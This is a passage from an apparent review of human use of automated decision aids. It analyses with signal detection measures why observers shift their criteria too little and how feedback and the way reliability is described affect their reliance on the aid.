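All three could produce the larger shortfall with better aids. As with half-sized shifts, falling short by the same fraction lowers d′ more when the best shift is larger. Matching the frequency of signals, for example, lowers d′ by about 0.07 with the 85% aid and 0.18 with the 96% aid. Pulling reliability towards 50% increases the difference further, because observers then also make a smaller fraction of the best shift when the aid is better.

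Some evidence suggests that people shift a smaller fraction of the best distance when the evidence is stronger. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Meyer's students responded to warnings in much the same way. Zheng and colleagues' participants shifted about three-quarters of the best distance for a message that implied odds of 3 to 1, while participants in the dot task, where the aid's odds of being right were about 14 to 1, shifted only about half. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

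*Leaving money on the table* found a larger shortfall on hard tasks, which helps to separate the causes. Suppose the aid is right 93.3% of the time and the observer's d′ falls from 2 to 1. An observer who underrates the aid as before still shifts 53% of the best distance and loses slightly less accuracy than on the easier task. An observer who matches the frequency of signals now shifts only 42% of the best distance, and the loss rises from 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. Underrating the aid therefore explains the effect of reliability well but not the effect of difficulty, while matching is consistent with the direction of both effects.

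Overconfidence could also explain the effect of difficulty if people overrate themselves more on hard tasks. Wiczorek and Meyer cite earlier research that found this, but Liang and colleagues' participants underestimated themselves on hard images. Bohil and Maddox's result does little to explain the effect, because an observer who shifts by 0.66 has more to gain from a larger shift on the harder task. Increasing the shift to 1.0 adds about 4.3 percentage points on the harder task and only 1.5 on the easier one.

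No single cause explains all the results. Matching the frequency of signals would produce the right pattern, but the shift would be two-thirds of the optimal size. Participants in the dot task shifted only about half the optimal amount, and Liang and colleagues' participants agreed with the algorithm even less than matching requires. A combination of sluggish criteria and a tendency to treat strong advice as weaker than it is seems more likely than overconfidence or effort alone.

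### Feedback, comparisons and other remedies

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment also tested feedback. All the students were told whether they were right during training, but only half were told in the main blocks. With the better aid, students without feedback had an aided d′ of 2.00, slightly worse than the 2.14 or so they would have got by flipping a coin at each disagreement. Feedback raised this to 2.48, not quite the aid's own 2.6. With the weaker aid, feedback made no difference (d′ was 1.60 without it and 1.61 with it).

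According to the paper's abstract, feedback also increased trust, but the results show no significant effect. Students who received feedback were more confident after working with the aid, perhaps because the rating covered decisions they had made with its help. So feedback improved the use of the better aid without the higher trust and lower confidence that Wiczorek and Meyer had expected to cause the improvement.

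The size of the students' criterion shifts seems to explain only part of their problem. With the better aid, feedback increased the average shift from 0.7 to 1.15, close to the best value of 1.23. A steady shift of 1.15 would have given a d′ of about 2.83, well above the students' 2.48. With the weaker aid, the average shift was 0.35 without feedback and 0.55 with it, on either side of the best value of 0.47. Such shifts should have raised d′ to almost 2, but the students did worse than they had alone.

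Deferring to the aid at random would produce this pattern. A student who deferred to the weaker aid on a random 22% of disagreements would have a d′ of 1.61 and appear to shift the criterion by 0.36, almost exactly the averages without feedback. A criterion that varied from trial to trial could have a similar effect. An observer who used the weaker aid consistently would have gained from it, although Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored it.

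Feedback doesn't guarantee good use of an aid, since participants in the dot task received it after every trial and still fell well short.

How a designer describes the aid's reliability can also matter. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had people look for threats in drone images while keeping a drifting circle on target. Some were told how often the automated detector was right overall, and others how often it was right when it reported a threat and when it reported none. A third group was told its hit rate and the proportion of harmless cases it correctly passed. This group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower. To use these rates, they would have had to combine them with the frequency of threats, which people find difficult.

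Liang and colleagues told people how their own accuracy compared with the algorithm's. In one experiment, some participants read that nobody in an earlier study had scored above 65% on the hard images, but that they could reach 70% by using the algorithm for those images. They also saw a comparison with the algorithm after each block. Liang and colleagues conclude that such comparisons promote the use of a decision aid. However, the advice also told people how good the algorithm was and when to defer to it, so its effect cannot be attributed only to better knowledge of their own accuracy.
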